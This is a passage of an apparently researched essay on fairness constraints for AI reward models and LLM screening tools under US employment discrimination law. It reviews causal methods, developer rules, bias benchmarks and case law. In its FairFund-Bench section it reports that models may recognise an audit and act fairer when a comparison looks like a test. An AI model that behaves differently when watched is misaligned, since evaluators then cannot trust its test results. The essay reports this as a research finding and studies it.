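A constraint that removed the direct and proxy effects would eliminate almost all of the effect of race on Gemini's scores. For Llama, it would increase the size of the total effect from 0.41 to 0.70. For GPT-4o-mini, it would give men a 1.63-point lead, where the total effect had been close to zero. An employer using that model might then face a new disparate impact claim and would have to prove that education and experience mattered for the job.

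#### What the direct effects measure

The direct effects are hard to interpret. The text résumés in this dataset do not state sex or race, so a model can infer them only from other details, mainly the name. *PopResume* suggests that the direct effects arise because models infer the group from names or education and use it in scoring. But names are proxies in the diagram, so an effect of the name should count as a proxy effect.

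The estimator may be counting some effects of first names as direct effects of sex, because it groups names into broad categories such as typically male, typically female and neutral. A model might respond differently to two neutral names, one of which is more common among men. The estimator cannot attribute that response to the name, so it may attribute it to sex. It also groups seven levels of education into three, which could lead it to count part of education's effect as direct.

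Some of the six cancellations may also be artefacts of estimation. Both the direct and indirect effects depend on an estimate of the score women would receive if they were treated as men but had women's mediators. The direct effect adds this estimate and the indirect effect subtracts it, so an error of one point raises one effect by a point, lowers the other by a point, and leaves the total unchanged.

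#### Whether the variables are in the right sets

*PopResume* calls its division of the variables "one plausible operationalization". Its most doubtful choice is to treat education as job-relevant for all five occupations, including construction labourers, because *Griggs* requires evidence that a diploma matters for the job.

A preference based on address may be lawful, although *PopResume* calls the proxy path impermissible under Title VII. The résumés give only the applicant's state, which is a much weaker indicator of race than a neighbourhood. An employer might also have a lawful reason to prefer a local applicant, for instance if the job requires a state licence. A neutral preference for certain addresses would normally fall under disparate impact, and the employer could try to justify it.

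An employer who marks down applicants with Black-sounding names comes close to treating them worse because of race, so the effect of names seems to belong with disparate treatment. Combining it with the effect of addresses mixes two claims that an applicant would have to prove in different ways.

### Editing the output instead of the reward

Okanović and colleagues let the user choose which effects to remove. In their running example, an analyst wants fictional life stories for testing an employment service. The analyst removes the direct effects of sex on employment and salary, but allows effects that run through education.

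The Causally Fair Generation system first identifies the variables in the request and fits a statistical model to survey data about the relevant population. It then takes a causal diagram from a library or prompts a language model to propose one. After the user chooses which effects to remove, the system adjusts the data accordingly, samples a record with a particular education, job and salary, and prompts the language model to write a story that fits the record.

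Data and the diagram determine the permitted effects without further assumptions only if the allowed variables satisfy a condition called backward closure. If a variable is allowed, every direct cause of it that the protected attribute affects must be allowed too. Education satisfies this condition in the example, but employment alone would not, because sex affects education, which affects employment.

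In the applicant's case, a developer could allow experience alone as long as neighbourhood does not affect it. If it does, backward closure requires the developer to allow neighbourhood too, which would exempt the proxy that the constraint was meant to remove. Backward closure is sufficient but not necessary, so the developer could instead make a stronger assumption. Okanović and colleagues assume that people keep their rank when circumstances change, which data cannot confirm. For example, someone with more experience than 70 per cent of comparable people in one group would also rank above 70 per cent in the other.

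The researchers tested the system with four language models on three US surveys and one synthetic population. For records generated in causal order, removing all three kinds of effect reduced the average gap in final outcomes, such as salary or diabetes, from 6.56 to 0.54 percentage points.

With the paths through education also allowed, the gap between women and men in the chance of earning less than $50,000 fell from 9.27 to 4.15 points in the synthetic population. Most of the remaining gap may reflect the user's choice to allow those paths. But when the user asked to remove only the direct effect, that effect fell from 6.65 to 2.25 points, and the education exception does not cover what remained.

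These results mainly show that the statistical adjustment works and that language models can write a story around given facts. A second model that read the stories recovered the sampled values at least 98.7 per cent of the time. The system does not change the language model's weights or its reward, so the model would still have its old biases if someone used it without the system.

It is also poorly suited to judging real people. A real résumé already contains education and experience that the applicant's race may have affected. Okanović and colleagues say that the natural way to restore the guarantee is to overwrite those details with the values the applicant would have had otherwise. That is reasonable for a fictional character, but an employer cannot easily base a hiring decision on education and experience the applicant does not have.

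### Partial substitutes in reward modelling

Nobody appears to have published a reward model trained with a path-specific constraint. The closest methods each implement part of the idea. For example, Choi and colleagues' conditional parity constraint lets a model use an unrestricted attribute in context, such as a pupil's age when adapting a lesson, but it does not trace how the sensitive attribute influences the unrestricted one.

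Sometimes a constraint should keep even the direct path. Demir and colleagues allow for this by exempting their dependent and agnostic prompts, but exempting a whole prompt does not help with a résumé, where some effects of race may be justified and others not.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to list the qualities that should matter in answers to a prompt, such as accuracy. In their method, CROME, this "oracle" then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one of those qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

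To suppress everything else, CROME takes two answers to one question and places them under an unrelated question, where neither is relevant. It labels the pair a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is lowest when $\Delta=0$. The developer does not need to know in advance which irrelevant features, such as length or formatting, the model might exploit.

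In one set of tests with a 9-billion-parameter model, CROME raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2 to 87.8 per cent. On versions of the test reworded without changing the meaning, accuracy rose from 60.0 to 73.1 per cent. Performance fell when the researchers built CROME's rewrites around features such as emoji and length instead of relevant qualities, so the result depends heavily on which qualities the researchers treat as relevant.

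These tests did not concern protected attributes, and CROME would not transfer easily to the applicant's case because it makes the reward model ignore irrelevant features of answers. Her name and address are in the prompt, and the only answers are "advance" and "reject". A developer could adapt the method by having the oracle list the relevant qualifications and then changing everything else on the résumé. The allowed set would then be whatever the oracle considered relevant to hiring, and might well include a diploma for a job that does not need one.

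*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead uses preference data to determine which information the reward should depend on. It splits a reward model's internal representation into a causal part, which should contain just enough information to predict preferences, and a non-causal part. An adversary helps remove information about the reward from the non-causal part. The paper tests the method on length and flattery. If annotators preferred white applicants, however, race would help predict their choices and could end up in the part that the method calls causal.

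### Who chooses the allowed paths

Researchers choose the allowed set in *PopResume*, the user chooses it in Causally Fair Generation, and a language model in effect chooses it in CROME. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court choosing it in two papers. Both papers use the same data on COMPAS, software that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, the imaginary court allows effects through age and sex but not through a defendant's criminal record, so the indirect effect of race on the predictions, 7.7 percentage points, counts as disparate impact. In *Mind the Gap*, the court allows effects through all three, and the imaginary auditors see no concerning violation in the indirect effect on the score. This court says nothing about disparities that a cutoff adds, so the auditors plan to raise them at the next hearing.

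In both papers, the predictions also show a direct effect of race, which neither court allows. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* estimates this effect at 6 points for the predictions and almost zero for actual reoffending. The audit therefore supports a firm conclusion about disparate treatment under either ruling, but the conclusion about disparate impact depends largely on what the court has already decided.

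A real court would not normally give a developer a list of allowed paths in advance. The developer of a general-purpose reward model has to choose the paths before any lawsuit, and each employer would still need evidence about its own job. An oracle's opinion that experience is relevant could not replace that evidence. The employer's records cover only people it hired, so if it used to reject applicants with little experience, it may have almost no data on how they would have performed.

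A court might also ask how the developer chose the allowed set. A developer who included experience after studying the job is in a better position than one who tried several sets and kept the one that favoured a particular race.

If the employer's records support a weight of only 0.04 per year of experience, the employer still has to defend 0.17 of the 0.25 gap that the constraint leaves, including the 0.05 from age.

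## What alignment pipelines enforce and measure in practice

No major AI developer appears to have documented an invariance constraint on the reward of a commercial model. Swap penalties, parity penalties and similar penalties come from published research, mostly on small open models. Developers instead publish rules of behaviour and test results for their commercial models. These mostly concern whether a model treats people alike regardless of group, and rarely how many people from each group it would select.

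### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion" (OpenAI, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists two more specific rules, one prohibiting hateful content directed at protected groups and the other titled "Uphold fairness".

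The fairness rule applies when the model helps with consequential decisions about people. It requires the model to apply the same standards to similar cases and to show no preference based on protected traits unless the law and the context call for one. This is close to the disparate treatment conception of discrimination, and it would likewise allow a penalty on employment gaps that applied to everyone. The rule does not require evidence that gaps matter for the job.

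Another of OpenAI's rules protects users. In one example, a user in traditional dress asks over video for dinner recipes. OpenAI wants the model to ask which cuisines the user likes, and the model would violate the rule by suggesting recipes from the culture associated with the clothes. But this rule is a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, so users and developers can override it without an explicit instruction.

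Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, instructs the model not to help a business discriminate illegally against the business's users. A job applicant whose résumé an employer pastes into a chatbot is not a user, so she would have to rely on the constitution's more general references to fairness and equality.

Google has also published a specification, according to *SpecEval* (2025), which audits 16 models against their developers' rules. The audit splits the rules into separate statements, generates prompts to test each one, and uses language models to judge the answers. The judges include the developer's own models, on the reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when that developer's models judge it.

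A judge that evaluates one answer at a time can detect discrimination only when it is evident in that answer, as when a model writes that mothers make unreliable employees. If the model scores a woman's résumé 6 out of 10 but would have given a man's identical résumé 7, the judge can't detect the difference because it has only the first score. If a developer uses such a judge to produce the reward, training can't penalize that difference either.

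OpenAI states that it trains its models to follow the Spec, but that its production models do not yet fully follow it. The Spec describes the intended behaviour, not the reward that produces it, so a published rule against discrimination is weak evidence that the loss contains a penalty like $\Omega_A$.

### Tests that developers report

BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, is one of the standard tests. OpenAI and Anthropic reported BBQ results in the 2025 system cards (the reports that accompany new models) for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reproduces a typical question. A Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the model has to choose who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that it's impossible to tell. A second version adds that the Christian confessed, which makes the Christian the correct answer.

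The ambiguous version tests for something like the conduct in *Manhart*, where an employer judged individual women by a generalisation about women. But BBQ questions do not allocate anything, and a model can answer every ambiguous one correctly by always declining to choose, which an employer with one vacancy can't do. The ambiguous score therefore means little without the score on the second version, where the model has to follow the evidence. Of the seven reward models that Elle tested, one never gave "cannot tell" the highest score and another favoured it.

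In OpenAI's first-person fairness study, Eloundou and colleagues ran a swap test on users by varying the user's stored name to suggest different genders, races or ethnicities. To protect users' privacy, they used a second language model to compare the responses and check for harmful stereotypes. Its ratings on gender matched human raters' more than 90 per cent of the time, but agreement was lower for race.

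Overall response quality did not differ by name. OpenAI reported that fewer than 1 per cent of the name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The rates were highest in an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in open-ended tasks such as writing a story. Users with typically female names received friendlier and simpler language slightly more often. Eloundou and colleagues also found that post-training, including reinforcement learning, reduced harmful stereotypes, whereas Demir and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO widened group differences. Both results can hold because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the reward favours.

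The study resembles a test for disparate treatment because it is a swap test. It is narrower than the legal but-for test in one respect, because its headline figure counts only differences that reflect a harmful stereotype, which the legal test does not require. If a bank's chatbot gave women a simpler explanation of a loan and they chose a worse product as a result, a court could find discrimination even if nobody would call the explanation a stereotype.

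Anthropic's DiscrimEval comes closer to the situations the statutes cover, since its questions include loan decisions, but it is also a swap test. None of these three tests uses a pool of real applicants whose experience, addresses and employment gaps differ by group, so they can't detect a disparate impact that arises through those differences.

### What audits of public reward models found

Developers generally keep the reward models behind their commercial chatbots private, so outside researchers audit public ones. A bias in a public reward model does not prove that any commercial chatbot has it. The bias may not even carry over to a policy trained against that reward model, because the policy's behavior also depends on the reference model, as does Choi and colleagues' reward-to-policy guarantee.

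#### Dialect

Mire and colleagues found a statistically significant drop in accuracy on African American Language in 12 of their 17 reward models, and the drop reached 7 percentage points in two. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model scored a refusal above an answer that revealed a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but reversed that ranking when the text was translated into African American Language.

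Another experiment by Mire and colleagues bears more directly on what a policy learns. They kept the prompt in African American Language and scored each answer in both that dialect and mainstream English. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher on average, with standardised differences between 0.34 and 0.85. This difference is a true margin because both versions answer the same prompt, so training on it would push a chatbot to reply in mainstream English. The machine translation may have exaggerated the difference. The right behaviour is also unclear, because in a study the paper cites, speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect than when it used standard English.

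Dialect is not a protected attribute, but scoring it lower would disadvantage Black people more than others, so this audit is one of the few that resemble a test for disparate impact. If an employer used such a reward model to grade writing samples and selected fewer Black applicants as a result, the employer would have to show that mainstream English mattered for the job. Swapping the words "black" and "white" in the prompts would not correct that disparity.

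#### Agreement with different groups

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, audited nine public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used the PRISM data, which come from more than 1,500 people around the world. For each group $s$, they computed the agreement rate $\alpha(s)$, the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranked as the user had. Their measure of disparity is the largest difference between any two groups:

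$$\Delta=\max_{s,s'}|\alpha(s)-\alpha(s')|$$

They also tested whether agreement varied across groups by more than chance would explain.

| Attribute | Largest difference between groups, across the nine models (percentage points) | Models with a significant result at the 5 per cent level |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
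| Employment status | 1.3 to 5.3 | 8 |
| Marital status | 2.0 to 7.3 | 7 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 |

The religion figures are the worst, which may be partly because the measure tends to give higher values when an attribute has many small groups. With ten religions, some of them rare in the data, the best and worst agreement rates would be far apart by chance alone. One model's 10.1-point difference for religion was not statistically significant. The evidence for ethnicity is stronger, since every model had a significant result. Ethnicity, religion and location also overlap in a worldwide sample, so these may not be three separate biases.

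This is much the same quantity that Choi and colleagues' constraints equalise, and employment law does not require it to be equal.

In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then scored the answers with reward models. On average, answers written from a white perspective scored −5.47, compared with −5.79 for a Black perspective and −6.33 for an Indigenous one. Non-religious answers scored −6.33, and Muslim answers −7.08. These differences are more meaningful than differences in raw rewards between prompts, because all the answers respond to the same questions. But the reward models were scoring a language model's idea of what members of each group would write, and clumsy or evasive portrayals might deserve lower scores.

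#### Whose opinions the scores match

Elle compared seven public reward models with survey respondents. For each question, Elle scored every possible answer $c$ and converted the scores into a distribution of opinion:

$$P(c\mid q)=\frac{\exp r(q,c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp r(q,c')}$$

The alignment score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the closer this distribution is to a group's real answers. The reward models' scores for all PRISM respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93.

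These scores depend partly on the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0 for two answers translate into an opinion split of 73 to 27 per cent, while rewards of 3 and 0 translate into 95 to 5, although the ranking is the same. A model that gives answers nearly equal rewards could match a divided public quite well without having learned anything about the public's opinions.

The order of the groups is more informative. On a set of 493 American survey questions, the seven models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched the opinions of people from the South and people with less formal education. Among ethnic groups the correlation was only 0.30, so the models did not share a clear racial pattern. Elle also tested prompts that described a group, for example by stating that the respondent was female, but these did not reliably bring the scores closer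 to that group's opinions. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, and newer models may differ.

An audit of whether a chatbot shares a group's opinions matters under discrimination law only if the opinions affect a decision, for example if annotators' views about working mothers lower the scores of women with employment gaps. The law does not entitle a group to a chatbot that agrees with it.

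The labels in this literature can be misleading. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found statistically significant differences between groups' average rewards in all eight leading reward models it tested, and calls this "disparate treatment". A difference in group averages is closer to the starting point of a disparate impact case, but it is not clearly evidence of disparate impact either, because raw rewards for different prompts have no common scale.

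### Attempts at repair

Li and colleagues also proposed a remedy called FaRM. It fine-tunes an existing reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, written from the perspectives of two groups, that the model had scored very differently. It minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2))^2\big]+\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\theta_0$ for their original values. In this formula $\lambda$ weights the second term, which limits how far the model may change, so a higher $\lambda$ means a weaker fairness constraint. At $\lambda=0$ the reward model could satisfy the objective perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

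For a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B, this reduced the disparity in agreement, averaged over the nine attributes, from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points. The model's scores on four standard categories of reward-model tests fell by between 5 and 11 points. Some of that loss may be unavoidable with this design, because the penalty pushes the scores of different answers to one question together even when one answer is more accurate. A swap penalty on a résumé avoids this problem because it compares scores for the same answer.

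FaRM would do little for the job applicant because it equalises the treatment of viewpoints, not of the people a decision is about.

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) describes a small reward model trained to detect biased reasoning. Four Llama models answered about 4,000 BBQ questions many times, producing 255,000 reasoning steps. GPT-4o-mini labelled about a fifth of these steps as biased. On a sample, its labels matched the researchers' labels 75 per cent of the time, while the researchers matched each other 88 per cent of the time.

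This reward model does not train the policy. When a language model has to make a decision, it writes several chains of reasoning, and each chain votes for its answer with a weight proportional to

$$\exp(f_k/\tau)$$

where $f_k$ is the average fairness score of chain $k$ and $\tau$ controls how much fairness counts. With $\tau=0.2$, a chain that scores 0.9 gets about twelve times the weight of one that scores 0.4. With $\tau=1$, it gets only 1.6 times the weight.

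Hall and colleagues refer to disparate treatment, and searching a decision-maker's reasoning for stereotypes resembles searching a manager's emails for evidence of intent. But they measure success by differences between groups. The difference in false-positive rates between African American and white defendants fell by 25 to 75 per cent in predictions of reoffending, and differences between men and women fell by more than 20 per cent in job screening. Neither figure measures whether changing one person's race or sex would change the decision.

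The method also depends on the bias being visible in the text. Macar and colleagues found that a language model's remarks about overqualified candidates could mediate much of a name's effect on its decisions. A single sentence that calls a candidate overqualified contains no stereotype, so the fairness model might well give it a high score.

### When the comparison is disguised

People often use a chatbot to compare several candidates at once. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tests what happens to racial and gender bias in that setting. It contains 600 appeals for money to pay medical bills, rent or tuition. Lukk wrote the appeal templates by hand, checked them against 1.3 million real crowdfunding campaigns, and used claimants' names to signal race and gender. Fourteen language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single appeals, ranked groups of appeals, and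 divided $10,000 among claimants.

Each group of appeals was either transparent or disguised. In a transparent group, every claimant told the same story and only the names differed. In a disguised group, each claimant told a different story, so no single prompt looked like a test. Lukk could still measure the effect of the names by rotating them so that, over many prompts, each race and gender appeared equally often with each story.

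| Dividing $10,000 | Transparent | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with an equal split, by race (median model) | 100% | 2% |
| Prompts with an equal split, by gender (median model) | 100% | 28% |
| Average size of the racial difference | $36 | $121 |
| Average size of the gender difference | $25 | $102 |

When only the names differed, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which gave equal amounts in only about a third of the prompts that varied race. When the stories differed too, the average differences between groups were three to four times larger.

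Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may recognise an audit and behave accordingly, they may have learned the expected response from similar bias tests in training, or equal shares may be the right answer when the stories are identical. Lukk observes that the last explanation does not account for the differences in the disguised prompts, since a principle of equal treatment should apply there too.

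The equal splitting was specific to race and gender. When the claimants' names stayed comparable and only the cause of their hardship changed, the median model split the money equally in 3 per cent of the transparent prompts. On average, models gave $469 more to people whose hardship came from outside events than to people whose own choices had caused it. Training has probably taught these models that race and gender should not affect such a decision, though these results can't show which part of training did so.

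#### How large the hidden difference is

The $121 is the average size of the difference, ignoring its direction, so it does not mean that Black claimants received $121 less than white ones. Random variation also inflates it, because positive and negative errors do not cancel out in this average.

Each model answered 840 of these prompts, spread over seven types, or about 120 of each type if the division was even. Suppose that a claimant's share varied with a standard deviation of $600 for reasons unrelated to race, even after the rotation of the stories. The difference between two groups' averages would then have a standard error of

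$$600\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{120}}\approx 77$$

dollars, and its average size would be about $62 even if the model ignored race completely. The $600 is only an illustration, but transparent prompts have almost none of this noise, because nearly every share is the same. The true ratio between disguised and transparent bias could therefore be different from three or four. The collapse in equal splitting is real, but it does not measure bias by itself, since different stories can justify different amounts.

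The direction of the bias also depended on the task. When the models rated one appeal at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When the models ranked several appeals, Asian claimants came slightly lower than white ones, and Black claimants did not clearly differ from them. All these effects are small. A developer who tested only single ratings would conclude that the model slightly favoured minorities, and correcting for that might push Asian claimants even lower when an employer asks for a ranking.

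#### What this means for training on pairs

Passing a test in which nearly identical candidates appear side by side is weak evidence that a model ignores race in ordinary use. Likewise, a model that learns in training to give equal amounts to claimants with identical stories has learned a rule that seldom applies in hiring, because two applicants hardly ever submit the same résumé.

This objection applies only partly to most swap tests. DiscrimEval and the training method from Demir and colleagues put the two versions in separate prompts, so the model never sees that only the group has changed. But a short artificial prompt that states someone's race can still look like a test. Lukk cites research in which models gave more desirable answers about gender when the prompt resembled an evaluation.

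A developer can keep the logic of the swap and use more realistic prompts. Suppose a prompt $x$ contains five different résumés, and $x'$ contains the same five with the names exchanged. Let $m_{jk}(x)$ be the reward margin for recommending résumé $j$ over résumé $k$, with both identified by number. The penalty is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|m_{jk}(x)-m_{jk}(x')\big|$$

If it reaches zero, the model's reward for choosing one résumé over another does not depend on which name is on which résumé. The résumés can differ as much as real ones do, and nothing in either prompt shows that the two prompts are being compared. This takes more computation than a single swap, because five names can be arranged in 120 ways, but a developer could sample a few arrangements for each prompt.

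This would still be a constraint against disparate treatment. Even in its disguised form, FairFund-Bench measures only disparate treatment, because Lukk assigned every kind of story equally often to every group. In a real applicant pool, employment gaps and addresses are distributed less evenly across groups, so a model could pass the disguised test perfectly and still reject most of the women because of their employment gaps.

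### Whether practice amounts to a partial ban on disparate treatment

Judging by the public evidence, current practice can reasonably be described as a partial ban on disparate treatment. OpenAI's fairness rule is based on comparing similar cases, and the tests that developers report mostly measure stereotyping or whether answers change with a name. Hardly anything in the rules or tests corresponds to business necessity or the search for a less discriminatory alternative.

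The ban is partial because models do not fully comply with it. *PopResume* found apparent direct effects of race or sex in 49 of 80 cases, though part of that result may come from how it grouped names. Compliance seems best where the comparison is obvious, which is also where developers can most easily test for it.

A ban on using race would produce no difference between groups, but in Lukk's single ratings and in Gaebler and colleagues' study of teaching applications, minority candidates scored slightly higher. This could reflect an imperfect ban, or training may have rewarded models for favouring groups that have faced discrimination, which is closer to the antisubordination view. Test results alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

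Researchers could test whether alignment training causes equal splitting by training a model with and without the examples that concern bias. Lukk suggests OLMo, whose developers release its training data and methods. If equal splitting appeared only with those examples, that would be good evidence that alignment training enforces a rule about race and gender. If it appeared either way, the models might simply be giving identical stories identical amounts. If the examples also raised minority candidates' ratings above those of white candidates with the same record, the training would be doing something other than banning disparate treatment.

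Different evidence would show that a developer was addressing disparate impact. The developer could publish the selection rates its model produces in realistic applicant pools, together with evidence that the criteria behind any disparity predict job performance. It could also document a reward penalty on those rates, or show that it compared several versions of a model and released one that performed as well as the others with a smaller disparity.

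## Whether training with group labels is itself disparate treatment

Most invariance constraints need group labels. A parity penalty compares scores between two races, so each training example needs a race label. A path-specific penalty needs the same labels to estimate the effects it penalizes, and a name swap relies on a list that sorts names by race. The developer therefore uses race in training to stop it from influencing the reward model. Some constraints also lower one group's scores. In the applicant example, the parity penalty produced a weight of −0.55 for members of group 1. A rejected member of that group could sue for disparate treatment and cite the constraint as evidence.

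The strength of that claim depends largely on what the developer does with the labels:

- The developer may use them only to measure, for instance to compare selection rates once training has finished.
- The developer may use them in training but give the finished model no label. Computer scientists call this a disparate learning process.
- The finished model may score people by group, either because it receives a label or because a later step corrects its scores.

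With language models, it is hard to tell a disparate learning process from scoring by group, because a reward model can infer race from names and score by it without a group label. Swapping the names in the trained model's inputs would reveal whether it does this.

### *Ricci* and the timing of a correction

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, 64 per cent of white candidates for captain passed, compared with 37.5 per cent each of Black and Hispanic candidates. All ten candidates eligible for the open lieutenant posts were white. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well on the exams then sued the city.

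The Court held, five to four, that the city had committed disparate treatment. The city had acted because the higher scorers were white, and its good intentions did not change that. An employer may act on race in this way only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven had no such basis. The ratio of the captain pass rates was about 0.59, but this disparity alone was not enough, and the city lacked good evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative.

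A developer would struggle to meet this standard. A parity penalty depends only on the measured gap, and the developer of a general-purpose chatbot rarely knows whether experience matters in a particular job.

But the standard applies only to conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment. The Court added that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven's consultant had deliberately oversampled minority firefighters when it studied the jobs, and the Court did not object. Justice Anthony Kennedy stressed that candidates had spent time and money preparing for an exam whose rules the city had already set.

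For a reward model, the design stage is the period before it scores any applicants. If an employer adopts a constrained model and then advertises the job, no applicant loses a result they had already earned. Suppose instead that the employer screens 100 men and 100 women, sees that 50 men and 30 women advanced, and runs the same résumés through a model retrained to close the gap. Any man who drops off the list has a claim much like the firefighters'.

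### The ban on adjusting test scores

Congress added a narrower rule to Title VII in 1991. Section 2000e-2(l) bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, sex or any other attribute that Title VII covers. The text has no exception for employers trying to reduce a disparity.

It is unclear whether a reward model counts as a test. Pauline Kim (2022) suggests in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that a model might fall outside the ban if it relies on existing records, such as a résumé, rather than on answers to set tasks. That defence would not help an employer whose reward model grades writing samples. The ban also applies only to hiring and promotion, so lenders face just the general rule against disparate treatment.

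A race-neutral rule can count as a score adjustment if an employer adopts it after seeing the scores and because of their racial distribution. New Haven argued that it could have read its charter's limit on promotions to the top scorers more loosely, which would have made more minority candidates eligible. The Supreme Court replied that this would have violated the ban on adjusting scores.

### *SFFA* and private employers

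In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), the Supreme Court struck down admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that counted race as one factor among many. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that because places are limited, giving some applicants an advantage because of race disadvantages others. On that reasoning, a public employer could hardly defend a model that added points by race.

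The decision applies less directly to private employers. It rests on the equal protection guarantee, which does not bind them, and on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which binds institutions that take federal money, such as Harvard. The Court did not overrule *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), which lets private employers adopt limited affirmative action plans under Title VII. But Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a concurrence that Titles VI and VII use nearly the same words, which gives plaintiffs an obvious argument for extending the ruling. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court also held that members of majority groups need no more evidence than other plaintiffs to prove a Title VII claim.

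*SFFA* did not settle whether an institution may choose a race-neutral rule to change its racial mix. That question matters most for constraints that use labels only during training, and the Court may answer part of it in the pending Maryland school case.

### Lawful design or racial classification

Kim argues that taking race into account is not in itself discrimination. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a federal appeals court held that an employer could advertise a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool, although this gave a white man more competition. Similarly, a developer might find that supervisors rate Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues, and remove those ratings from the training data. White applicants would then lose an advantage they were never entitled to.

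Kim also doubts that a rejected white applicant could prove causation. There is no single correct model that developers would have built without the concern about race, because they choose among many datasets, features and training methods, and chance also affects the result. In experiments that Kim cites, removing one person from the training data sometimes changed the result for somebody else. At most, the applicant could show that the constraint had changed their odds.

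This argument is weaker for a constraint with an explicit weight. A developer can train the same reward model twice, with the same data and random seed, once with $\lambda=0$ and once with the chosen value, and then list the applicants whose results differ. A court could treat that list as evidence of but-for causation. Kim could still make the separate argument that nobody was entitled to the unconstrained model's result.

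Kim also thinks that the advice in *Bostock* to "change one thing at a time" suits human decision-makers but not algorithms, and that the question for a model should be what would have happened if its designers had not taken race into account. If courts accepted this, minority plaintiffs would be worse off too when a reward model has absorbed annotators' prejudice without anyone intending it, because their best evidence in such a case is a test that changes only the applicant's name.

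The law professor Deborah Hellman goes further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that even using race inside an algorithm is not clearly disparate treatment. She argues that designers leave race out because they believe the law requires it, and that their models make more mistakes as a result. Kim gives the example of housing stability, which may predict reoffending less well for minorities than for white people. A model that cannot use race has to give housing stability the same weight for everyone. Kim thinks a model could lawfully use race to correct this, as long as it does not systematically favour one group.

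Other scholars assume that these methods do discriminate. By Kim's account, Jason Bent concludes in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) that an employer who adds a race-aware fairness constraint has probably committed disparate treatment. The employer's best defence would then be *Weber*, which requires a clear racial imbalance in a traditionally segregated job and a plan that does not unnecessarily harm other workers. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Ho and Xiang expect courts to treat such methods as "algorithmic affirmative action", and warn that equal protection cases increasingly forbid fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. These scholars also want to defend fairness constraints, but under their approach the employer or government must justify each one.

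The two sides disagree less than it seems. Kim accepts that methods designed to produce proportional outcomes are probably illegal, and calls the status of methods that automate the correction during training "quite uncertain". Most parity penalties fall into one of these two categories. Kim has the better reading of *Ricci* where a developer removes an identified flaw before the model scores anyone, because the opinion expressly protects fair design. The opinion offers much less protection to a developer who lets an optimiser change whatever weights will close a gap.

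### What a group-blind model can learn

Harned and Wallach describe using group labels in training but not in the finished model as a "Goldilocks" solution, because it can reduce bias and, in their view, complies with Title VII. They compare it to auditing procedures that the law already accepts. Kim writes that several vendors of screening software advertise this design.

Lipton and colleagues used a simulation to show how training a group-blind model for parity can go wrong. They created 2,000 job candidates whose past employers had hired on experience alone. The men averaged about 11 years of experience and the women about five. The women also tended to have longer hair, which had never affected hiring. The trained model selected men and women at nearly equal rates, but did so partly by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom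 the old process would have hired.

The same thing happened with real applications. Lipton and colleagues used data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science and simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The group-blind parity model rejected 43 applicants whom an ordinary model admitted, including five women whose records resembled those of male applicants. Gender was hard to predict from the records, so the model often got it wrong.

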